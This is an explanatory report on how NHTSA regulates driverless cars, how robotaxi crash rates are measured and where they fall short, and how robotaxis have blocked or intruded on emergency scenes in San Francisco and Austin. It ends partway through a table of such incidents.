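# Driverless Car Safety Beyond Crash Rates and the Recall and Enforcement Powers of NHTSA

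## NHTSA, robotaxis and who regulates what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of motor vehicles in the United States, including driverless cars. Companies that run driverless cars usually defend their safety by citing a crash rate, the number of crashes of a stated kind divided by miles driven. But a fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still block an ambulance, enter a fire scene or drive past a police officer signaling it to stop, all without a collision. In a letter of July 8, 2026, NHTSA told developers that a car that cannot deal safely with emergency crews endangers the public whether or not it crashes. It remains an open question whether NHTSA should judge these cars by their collisions or by how they drive, and how much authority American law gives it over either.

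### Standards, defects and self-certification

NHTSA is part of the U.S. Department of Transportation. Its powers over vehicles go back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act). In *National AV Safety Forum*, a March 2026 speech, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison described the agency's two main jobs under the Act. One is to write and enforce minimum performance standards, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The other is to police defects, meaning flaws in design, construction or performance that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, even where no standard covers the technology.

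There are dozens of standards, covering things such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. NHTSA credits them with saving about 866,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Under the Act, a new standard must be objective and practicable and must come with a test that others can repeat. Getting from research to a finished rule takes seven years on average, Morrison explained in *SAE Government/Industry Meeting*, a speech from early 2026. Braking suits this approach because a tester can press the pedal with a known force and measure the stopping distance. It is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car behaves sensibly beside a burning house.

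NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale. The manufacturer determines which standards apply, checks that the vehicle meets them, certifies that it does, and starts selling it or, if it is a robotaxi, operating it. In the European Union, by contrast, a national authority first approves the vehicle type. NHTSA checks afterwards, and can demand information, obtain and test equipment, or open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If the vehicle falls short, NHTSA can require a recall.

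Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat car with no fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, followed this order. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and notified NHTSA that it had certified them. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an "audit query" the same day to examine the process and data behind the certification, in particular how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that by mid-September NHTSA had ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with $139 million at stake. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version, so outsiders could not check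 Tesla's reasoning. Tesla kept registering Cybercabs in the meantime.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, took the slower route of petitioning NHTSA for an exemption from the standards it could not meet. NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026. Stan (2026) contrasted this with Tesla's self-certification at the time, in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

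The Cybercab dispute concerns pedals and mirrors, so it is something of a side issue for emergency scenes. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is engaged, and no federal standard covers how well it drives. As a result, Morrison said, vehicles that meet the applicable FMVSS can go on public roads. Most driverless deployments so far have used cars that still have a steering wheel and pedals, which makes compliance routine, but certification is no evidence of how such a car will respond to a fire engine. NHTSA still has its defect power, which it normally uses after something has gone wrong on the road.

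### Level 4 and the company-owned fleet

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person at the wheel must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when those conditions end. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its limits, such as part of one city, and needs no human to step in. Level 5 would have no such limits, and nobody has deployed it. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles that carry paying passengers under an automated driving system (ADS), usually with nobody at the wheel.

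Nearly every developer has some way for staff to guide a car from a distance, which the industry calls remote assistance. Morrison described a wide range of arrangements. In the most limited, the car sends an employee a yes-or-no question about a scene it cannot interpret. Some companies let the employee nudge the car in a direction or lay a trail of points for it to follow, and a few may have a full set of controls for driving it remotely.

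Robotaxi companies commonly own the cars as well as the software, which changes what a recall involves. In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer must notify every owner and pay for the repair, but it depends on owners to bring their cars in. Waymo, the largest American operator, issued a recall over flooded roads in spring 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the public document in which a manufacturer describes a defect and its remedy, Waymo noted that it owned every potentially affected vehicle and so knew what software each one was running. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the whole fleet had received an interim remedy, a temporary measure until a permanent fix, by April 20, four days before the recall began, and Waymo did not need to send the usual notices to consumers. A company that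 owns its fleet can also take its cars off a whole class of road overnight, which would be hard to do with privately owned cars.

Company ownership also makes it harder for NHTSA to learn of safety problems. The agency ordinarily hears about them from manufacturers, dealers, consumers, police and online reports, but a company-owned robotaxi has no dealer and no private owner to complain. The company under investigation also holds the driving logs. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, but not incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. Independent evidence of those incidents has to come from passengers, bystanders and, above all, the police and fire crews who encounter the cars on the job.

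Tesla sells cars with Level 2 driver assistance to the public and also runs its own robotaxi service, so a Tesla recall can involve customers' cars or robotaxis.

### Federal vehicles, state drivers

Broadly, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. The Congressional Research Service lists driver licensing, traffic law and its enforcement, safety inspections, and insurance and liability as state responsibilities. Some states also require a permit to operate without a human driver. This division is reasonable when the driver is a person, but an ADS is both vehicle equipment and the driver. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus may therefore both break a state traffic law and reveal a safety defect subject to federal regulation.

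Where a federal vehicle safety standard is in effect, 49 U.S.C. 30103(b) allows a state to have its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. As worded, that clause applies only where a federal standard exists, and none exists for driving competence. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted laws on automated vehicles.

Operators dislike the variation in state rules. At the federal forum in March 2026, Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, complained of a "patchwork" in which each state has a slightly different requirement, and asked for a federal standard that applies everywhere (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DRIVING THE NEWS*, 2026). Such a standard would probably take away some of the states' freedom to set their own rules. Whether that would be a loss depends on how demanding the federal standard was.

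Waymo dealt with both state and federal regulation in November 2026. California regulators barred its cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents. Waymo then chose to suspend interstate driving nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Two days later, it recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. California's order could stop the cars only within the state, while the recall covered the entire fleet's software but left the cars in service.

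The National Transportation Safety Board, another federal body involved in these cases, investigates crashes and other incidents at its own discretion. It sends recommendations to NHTSA but cannot order a recall.

### Who runs the fleets

Recall filings are the most convenient public count of the cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, because a company has to state how many vehicles a defect affects. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that a December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The November 2026 recalls covered 4,488, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives as all of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The count rose by nearly half in under a year, though the comparison is rough because the earlier recall covered only certain cars with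 Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system.

The volume of driving matters as much as the number of cars. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, put the company's volume at well over 400,000 trips a week in March 2026. At 400,000 trips a week, a mistake that happens once in 100,000 trips would happen about four times a week.

Zoox is tiny by comparison, with 105 vehicles in a filing of July 2026.

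The number of Tesla robotaxis in service is harder to establish. On November 17, 2026, Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Y cars) and 1,321 Waymo vehicles, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article adds that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. The number in service may be much lower. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by November 26. Riders' sightings are a crude measure and will miss some working cars, so the number of Cybercabs in service was probably between 518 and 1,107. As of early December, Tesla was running Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on December 10.

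Tesla has driven far fewer autonomous miles than Waymo. It announced 10 million on December 2, 2026, compared with more than 200 million for Waymo. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether Tesla's total includes miles under human supervision. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report does separate out some miles driven without a safety monitor. Its cars in Dallas covered 608,130 such miles between January 22 and October 18, second only to Austin.

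### The federal AV Framework

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a federal framework for automated vehicles, the AV Framework, in April 2025. Morrison's 2026 version has three pillars. NHTSA is to prioritize the safety of automated vehicles already operating on public roads, remove regulatory barriers not needed for safety, and enable commercial deployment, including of vehicles without a steering wheel or brake pedal.

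Much of the work so far has been deregulatory. NHTSA has simplified its crash reporting, widened its exemption programs and begun to rewrite standards that assume a human driver, starting with gear shifting, windshield defrosting and wipers. Morrison defends this by arguing that a foot pedal does not make a vehicle safer if no human will ever drive it, which is reasonable on its own terms. By September 2026 the agency had begun work on eight rulemakings in a year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes that work.

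Morrison told the March forum that public trust requires "a cop on the beat" and pointed to the defect investigations NHTSA had opened and the recalls it had pushed for. An agency that writes fewer rules about a car's equipment has to rely more on enforcement against cars that drive badly. The drawback is that driving defects then tend to be discovered after the cars are already on public streets, around people who never agreed to take part in a test.

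Morrison also announced work toward minimum standards for ADS competence, but conceded that no government has yet written truly objective ones. The agency would have to decide which aspect of driving to measure, how to measure it, and how safe is safe enough. NHTSA asked for comments on a framework for ADS safety in December 2020 and was still analyzing them in March 2026, which suggests the standards will take a long time. Until a standard exists, the defect power is the main federal control over how a robotaxi drives.

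## How crash rates are measured and what they leave out

A crash rate is a simple fraction, usually scaled to a million miles:

crash rate = (crashes of a stated kind ÷ miles driven) × 1,000,000

Between 2021 and the end of 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 64 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough for a police report. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The choice of which crashes to count and which human drivers to compare with can change this result a great deal.

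Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated these figures for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by auto insurers. They had to get the mileage from Waymo, but they counted the crashes themselves.

### Counting by hand

Until June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order required robotaxi companies to report almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Police records of human crashes include few contacts this minor. California and Texas set the threshold for a police report at $1,000 of damage, and many drivers do not report even crashes that exceed it.

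To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues took all companies' reports from July 2021 to December 2024, 1,692 in total. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of those, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event was not a crash. They read the remaining 736 one by one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. An airbag deployment always counted, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not. Two of the three authors had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case where they did not.

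They judged 22% of the crash involvements to be police-reportable or possibly so, with 80 coded "yes" and 79 "maybe". Including the maybes was the cautious choice because it raises Waymo's rate. As a check, they looked for signs in the reports that the police had been involved, and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The coding is subjective, but it seems to be related to whether the police were involved.

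Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crash involvements, enough to show how much the severity threshold matters. Only the middle row below is reported in the paper, and the other two are derived from its counts.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Rate per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or possibly so | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
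| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is not a fair comparison because it compares raw crash reports, which include parking-lot scrapes, with police-reported crashes. People can easily make this comparison by accident because both sets of figures are public.

The overall result is statistically solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40 for the ratio of 0.32. Results for particular kinds of crash are based on much less evidence. Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on two crashes. Other vehicles struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but it is based on three crashes, and the interval is so wide (0.38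 to 3.69) that the figure is almost meaningless. The 85% reduction in single-vehicle crashes is better supported. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said the cars had never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Many narratives lack detail, and companies had blacked out part of nearly all of them. The data stop at the end of 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use freeways. Waymo's results in the cities studied may not apply to new cities or other companies. Teoh and colleagues also call the method unsustainable, because someone has to read every narrative and the number of incidents keeps growing. A similar analysis that ran only six months longer, to June 2025, started with nearly 50% more incidents.

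### Crashes that people never report

People fail to report many crashes, so police data make human drivers look safer than they are. To correct for this, the IIHS researchers counted only the Waymo crashes that a person would have reported. Waymo instead adds the missing crashes to its human benchmark. For injury crashes, it bases the adjustment on NHTSA research, which estimates that about 32% are never reported to police.

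Correcting for crashes that are never reported to police accounts for only a small part of the gap between Waymo and its benchmark. The corrected benchmark, averaged over Waymo's cities, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If 68% of such crashes are reported, the uncorrected figure is about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to about 74%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate of reporting may not suit each of its cities. It applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they should.

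Uneven reporting may also explain why, in the IIHS results, Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. (In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.) Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure might reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's data are consistent with that. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco records and 29% in Phoenix, which is what we would expect if police seldom record minor collisions in San Francisco. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting, $300, probably adds to the difference. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate.

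### Which human drivers, on which streets

The usual benchmark is the average crash rate of all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but they add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". A sober driver who is watching the road would be a tougher benchmark, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober, which we would need to calculate a crash rate. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test its software's collision avoidance, but it has no crash rate for that driver.

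Insurance records allow one stricter comparison. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied about 25 million miles of driving by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven vehicles overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with recent models, which have better safety equipment, so having a newer car evidently explains little of the gap. It is still unknown how much of the gap exists because some human drivers are drunk.

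Counting crashes rather than crashed vehicles can also make a comparison misleading. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look about 75% worse.

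The human crash rate also depends on which streets are counted. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so IIHS and Waymo both leave them out of the human figures. The IIHS researchers used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone. The table shows how both sets of choices affect the rate of injury crashes.

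| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

The crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is five times as high in Waymo's analysis as in the IIHS one. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets, though the periods differ too. The rate for Waymo's cars is also more than twice as high in Waymo's analysis, chiefly because it includes every alleged injury, however slight. Over all cities, however, the two analyses show almost the same reduction in crashes relative to human drivers. That agreement between different methods is good evidence that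 Waymo's advantage is real. The rates from the two analyses still should not be mixed, because comparing the IIHS rate for Waymo with Waymo's benchmark for humans would give a reduction of 93%, which neither analysis supports.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has no occupants who could be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was carrying someone. So some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Waymo answers that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fall by about as much as injuries do. That seems a fair reply to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

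### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Compared with its human benchmark for surface streets, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. It also reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. All these figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

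Waymo draws its 95% intervals as bars on charts, but the published reductions are enough to estimate them. The serious-injury reduction corresponds to 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the counts are 183 and 1,024, and the interval is about 79% to 85%. These ranges account only for chance, not for a badly chosen benchmark, which could matter more.

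In a September 24, 2026 post, Waymo used the same figures to claim that at least 841 people had avoided injury. It subtracted the actual number of injury crashes from the predicted number and assumed one injured person per crash. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the estimate drops to a little over 500.

The peer-reviewed version of this comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, is older and covers fewer miles (56.7 million). Waymo's summary lists reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists, 82% for motorcyclists and 96% at intersections, without confidence intervals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction for suspected serious injuries at 85%. Waymo applies the same methods to its current data, so the reviewers have in effect examined the approach but not the latest results.

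Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. That is a reduction of only 48%, and these crashes make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. The IIHS study also found that, among the common crash types, being hit from behind improved the least. An alert driver cannot always avoid being hit from behind, but a robotaxi that brakes abruptly or stops unexpectedly would also add to this category. The published totals do not separate crashes the robotaxi contributed to from those it could not avoid.

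### Why deaths take so many miles

Deaths matter most, and they are so rare that a crash rate is slow to reveal anything about them. Americans die on the road at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has driven *m* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of so clean a record would be e^(−*rm*). That chance falls to 5% when *rm* reaches about 3, so the mileage needed to rule out a rate of *r* with 95% confidence is

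*m* = 3 ÷ *r*

Human drivers average 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. That would not show how much lower. Showing that the rate is less than half the human average would take 500 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, showing that the rate is below the human average takes about 395 million miles instead of 250 million.

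Over shorter distances, a record of no fatal crashes is weak evidence of safety. The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so average drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to have 1.1, and about a third of the time they would have none.

Waymo says that it does not yet have the miles to test fatal crashes on their own, but its mileage is growing fast enough to change this. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and rose by about 50 million in the following quarter. If that pace held, the fleet had driven about 350 million miles by early December. For now, Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries, which are common enough to test with fewer miles. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles,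 a fleet with no serious injuries would need only about 14 million miles to show that its rate was lower.

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few in each group. As a result, a fault introduced in last month's update would barely change a crash rate calculated over several years of driving.

### Companies without a usable rate

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could give a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo voluntarily supplies its driverless mileage. The researchers found 53 crash involvements for Zoox, of which 10 were police-reportable or possibly so. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell whether 10 is a good record or a bad one. None of the 10 happened in driverless operation, so they are also weak evidence of how safe Zoox's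 current robotaxis are.

The same study includes 50 such crashes for Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The authors judged 35% of Cruise's crash involvements to be police-reportable or possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. These percentages compare how serious the reported crashes were, but again cannot show how often they happened.

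Tesla's robotaxi service began after the study period. Its announced total of 10 million autonomous miles may include some under human supervision, which would make it the wrong total for calculating a driverless crash rate. Even if all 10 million were driverless, Tesla would need 14 million miles without causing a serious injury to show a lower serious-injury rate than Waymo's human benchmark.

A crash report's narrative is often the only place where an outsider can learn what the car did before the impact, and some companies have withheld theirs entirely. NHTSA lets companies claim the narrative as confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended limits. Teoh and colleagues asked NHTSA to ban companies from withholding whole narratives.

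According to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026), the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies considers crash rates insufficient for pricing insurance. The association says that before insurers can rate automated miles differently from human ones, they need credible loss data on how often claims arise, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. A light knock can produce a large repair bill for a car with expensive sensors on the outside, so a low crash rate could coincide with a high average claim.

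### What the Standing General Order requires

All of the national crash data on robotaxis comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. The roughly 106 companies it names must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was engaged at any point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

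A company must report a crash within five days if anyone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if its car was the only vehicle involved or hit something. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

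Earlier versions of the order had no $1,000 threshold. NHTSA added it largely to filter out cases where another vehicle bumps a stationary robotaxi. The change should spare researchers some of the sorting that IIHS did by hand. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, objected that the 2025 version dropped some reporting and did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies. It still considers mandatory reporting essential, as it told NHTSA in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

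The order defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. If a robotaxi delays a fire engine without touching it, the incident therefore doesn't appear in the reports or the crash count, even if someone dies because the crew arrived late. If the fire engine scrapes a stationary robotaxi while passing it, the contact normally doesn't have to be reported either, as long as it does less than $1,000 of damage, nobody goes to the hospital and no vehicle needs towing.

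The order can require a report on a collision between other vehicles. If the fire engine swerves around the robotaxi and hits a parked car, the order treats the robotaxi as involved when it contributed to the impact or someone alleges that it did. The company must then report the crash if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The crash would still be missing from Waymo's published rate, which includes only crashes in which something touched a Waymo vehicle. Waymo uses this rule because police databases do not count untouched vehicles either. Waymo also says that its figures account for the danger of its cars stopping in the road, but they count only cases in which another vehicle hits the stopped car.

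In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive and many proposing changes. In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order as it was. It declined to require reports of near misses or other events without an impact, citing the extra burden on companies. It also declined to collect fleet mileage, saying the order is an early warning system for defects and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That position is coherent for an agency looking for defects, but it leaves the public dependent on companies' willingness to publish their mileage.

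NHTSA can still act on events without a crash. According to the order, the agency will consider information about "non-crash incidents" and may open defect investigations based on it. In the May notice, NHTSA also mentioned plans to make the order a permanent regulation through a rulemaking, which may give the public another opportunity to ask for wider reporting.

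## What goes wrong when a driverless car meets an emergency scene

Most of the evidence about driverless cars at emergency scenes comes from fire and police departments. First-responder interference means a driverless car entering an emergency scene, blocking an emergency vehicle or ignoring responders' signals, whether or not it hits anything. To avoid it, the car must notice the emergency, understand the situation, follow an officer's directions and decide whether to stop, pull over or leave. If the car cannot decide, a remote employee has to help it, and if that fails, someone at the scene has to move it. Crews have recorded failures at each step.

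### San Francisco's record from 2022 and 2023

The most detailed record comes from San Francisco, where Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars by 2023. Firefighters reported their encounters with the cars on a form meant for unusual occurrences. Mission Local's *SF cops, firefighters vent prior to big vote on driverless car expansion* (2023) counted about 55 of these reports in just over a year, most of them since April 2023. By June the reports were so routine that the fire department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to a separate Mission Local article (2023).

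City officials took their complaints to state regulators on August 7, 2023, days before a vote on letting both companies sell rides throughout the city at all hours. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began, which they thought was probably a fraction of the true number because neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly. The fire department's own reports described cars blocking crews on their way to a call, stopping in front of fire stations and driving into emergency scenes. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* described two cases from the same period in which a robotaxi blocked a station's driveway and another station had to send the ambulance.

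Ten days after that meeting, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine at Polk and Turk Streets. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) reports that the engine had its lights and siren on, and that the car's one passenger left in an ambulance with injuries Cruise believed were not severe. Cruise said that buildings hid the engine until it was very close, and that the engine had gone through a red light and was in the oncoming lane. In a statement quoted by IoT World Today's *Cruise to Cut Self-Driving Taxi Fleet in Half After Crashes*, Cruise added that the car had recognized the risk and braked. Cruise's account fairly describes a difficult intersection, but fire engines on emergency calls often run red lights in the wrong lane, and a car in city traffic has to allow for that.

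California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, as Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reported.

### Noticing and understanding the scene

On March 21, 2023, a storm brought down trees and trolley wires along Clay Street in San Francisco. A fire crew closed one block with caution tape and warning boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape, caught a hanging wire on their roof equipment, dragged it half a block uphill and broke through a second line of tape before they stopped. The transit agency had already cut the power, so nobody was hurt. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports, which contain the crew's account, note that the cars did not recognize the closure or the heavy wire in front of them.

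Other cars stopped for an obstacle but then kept going. On June 12, 2022, a Cruise car came to a complete stop at fire hoses full of water, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. At a hose drill on April 14, 2023, another Cruise car stopped at the traffic cones, then continued into the work area and through the stream of water. Because both cars stopped first, their sensors had probably detected the obstacles, and the mistake was the decision to continue. If so, better detection of cones would not fix the problem.

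NHTSA's July 2026 letter used a term that covers both problems, "functional insufficiency," which means a shortfall in what a system can perceive or decide rather than a broken part. The letter also lists flashing lights, flares and smoke among the missed cues. Missed smoke cues led to a Zoox recall.

Many emergency scenes have no cones. On April 18, 2023, a Cruise car drove up to a building fire on Howard Street and stopped about ten feet behind an engine that was supplying water. The fire vehicles all had their emergency lights on. The crew tried to disable the car, which stayed for about ten minutes and then left by itself. A senior officer who reviewed the report objected that fire crews could not be expected to put out cones or flares at every fire for driverless cars. A human driver can tell that the street is closed without cones or flares, by seeing the engine, the hoses and the people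 running about.

Police scenes can be even harder to recognize. CarPro's *Waymo robotaxi drives into active crime scene* describes a Waymo that drove into a police stop in Los Angeles where officers had their guns drawn. A system that checks for vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings may have classified the street as drivable.

### Hand signals and traffic lights

In manual traffic control, a person directs traffic with hand signals that override lights and signs. A driverless car has to recognize that the person has authority, that the gesture is meant for it and not the next car, and that it should follow the gesture even when the traffic light forbids it. Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that the cars do not always respond properly to officers directing traffic. Austin police have seen the problem since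 July 2023. Lieutenant William White told city council members in April 2026 that the cars were obeying traffic signals more than they obeyed officers.

The best-documented failure happened in Austin on March 1, 2026, after a shooting that killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets with ambulances backing up behind them. According to the Austin Chronicle, police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

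The light must have turned green at some point in those minutes, so the cars were probably not just following it instead of the officers. It seems more likely that they could not resolve the conflicting cues. Waymo recalled its software over police hand signals that November. The same month, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a San Francisco Waymo trying to get around police cars that were slowing traffic.

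### When stopping is the hazard

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that companies generally program their cars to stop and request remote assistance when the software cannot determine what to do. Stopping is usually sensible because a stationary car cannot run anyone over, and on a wide road other drivers can go around it.

On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, however, the stopped car fills the only lane and can endanger someone several blocks away by delaying an ambulance or fire engine. San Francisco's fire officials told regulators in 2023 that a fire can double in size in one minute. Depending on where the car is, the safe action may be to pull over, turn into a driveway, reverse, or keep going to the next corner and get out of the way there.

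The table lists cases in which a stopped car blocked emergency crews. The 2022 and 2023 cases come from the fire department's reports. The 2025 case comes from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026). The last case comes from the Austin Chronicle and from Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

| Date and place | What the car did | Delay | Known outcome |
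|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2022, 17th Street, San Francisco | A Cruise car stopped beside a stationary garbage truck, leaving a fire engine no way through | Until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved it | The engine continued to a working fire |
| March 21, 2023, Palou Avenue, San Francisco | A Waymo turned in front of a fire battalion's vehicle and stopped | About 1 minute | Dispatchers had canceled the call by then |
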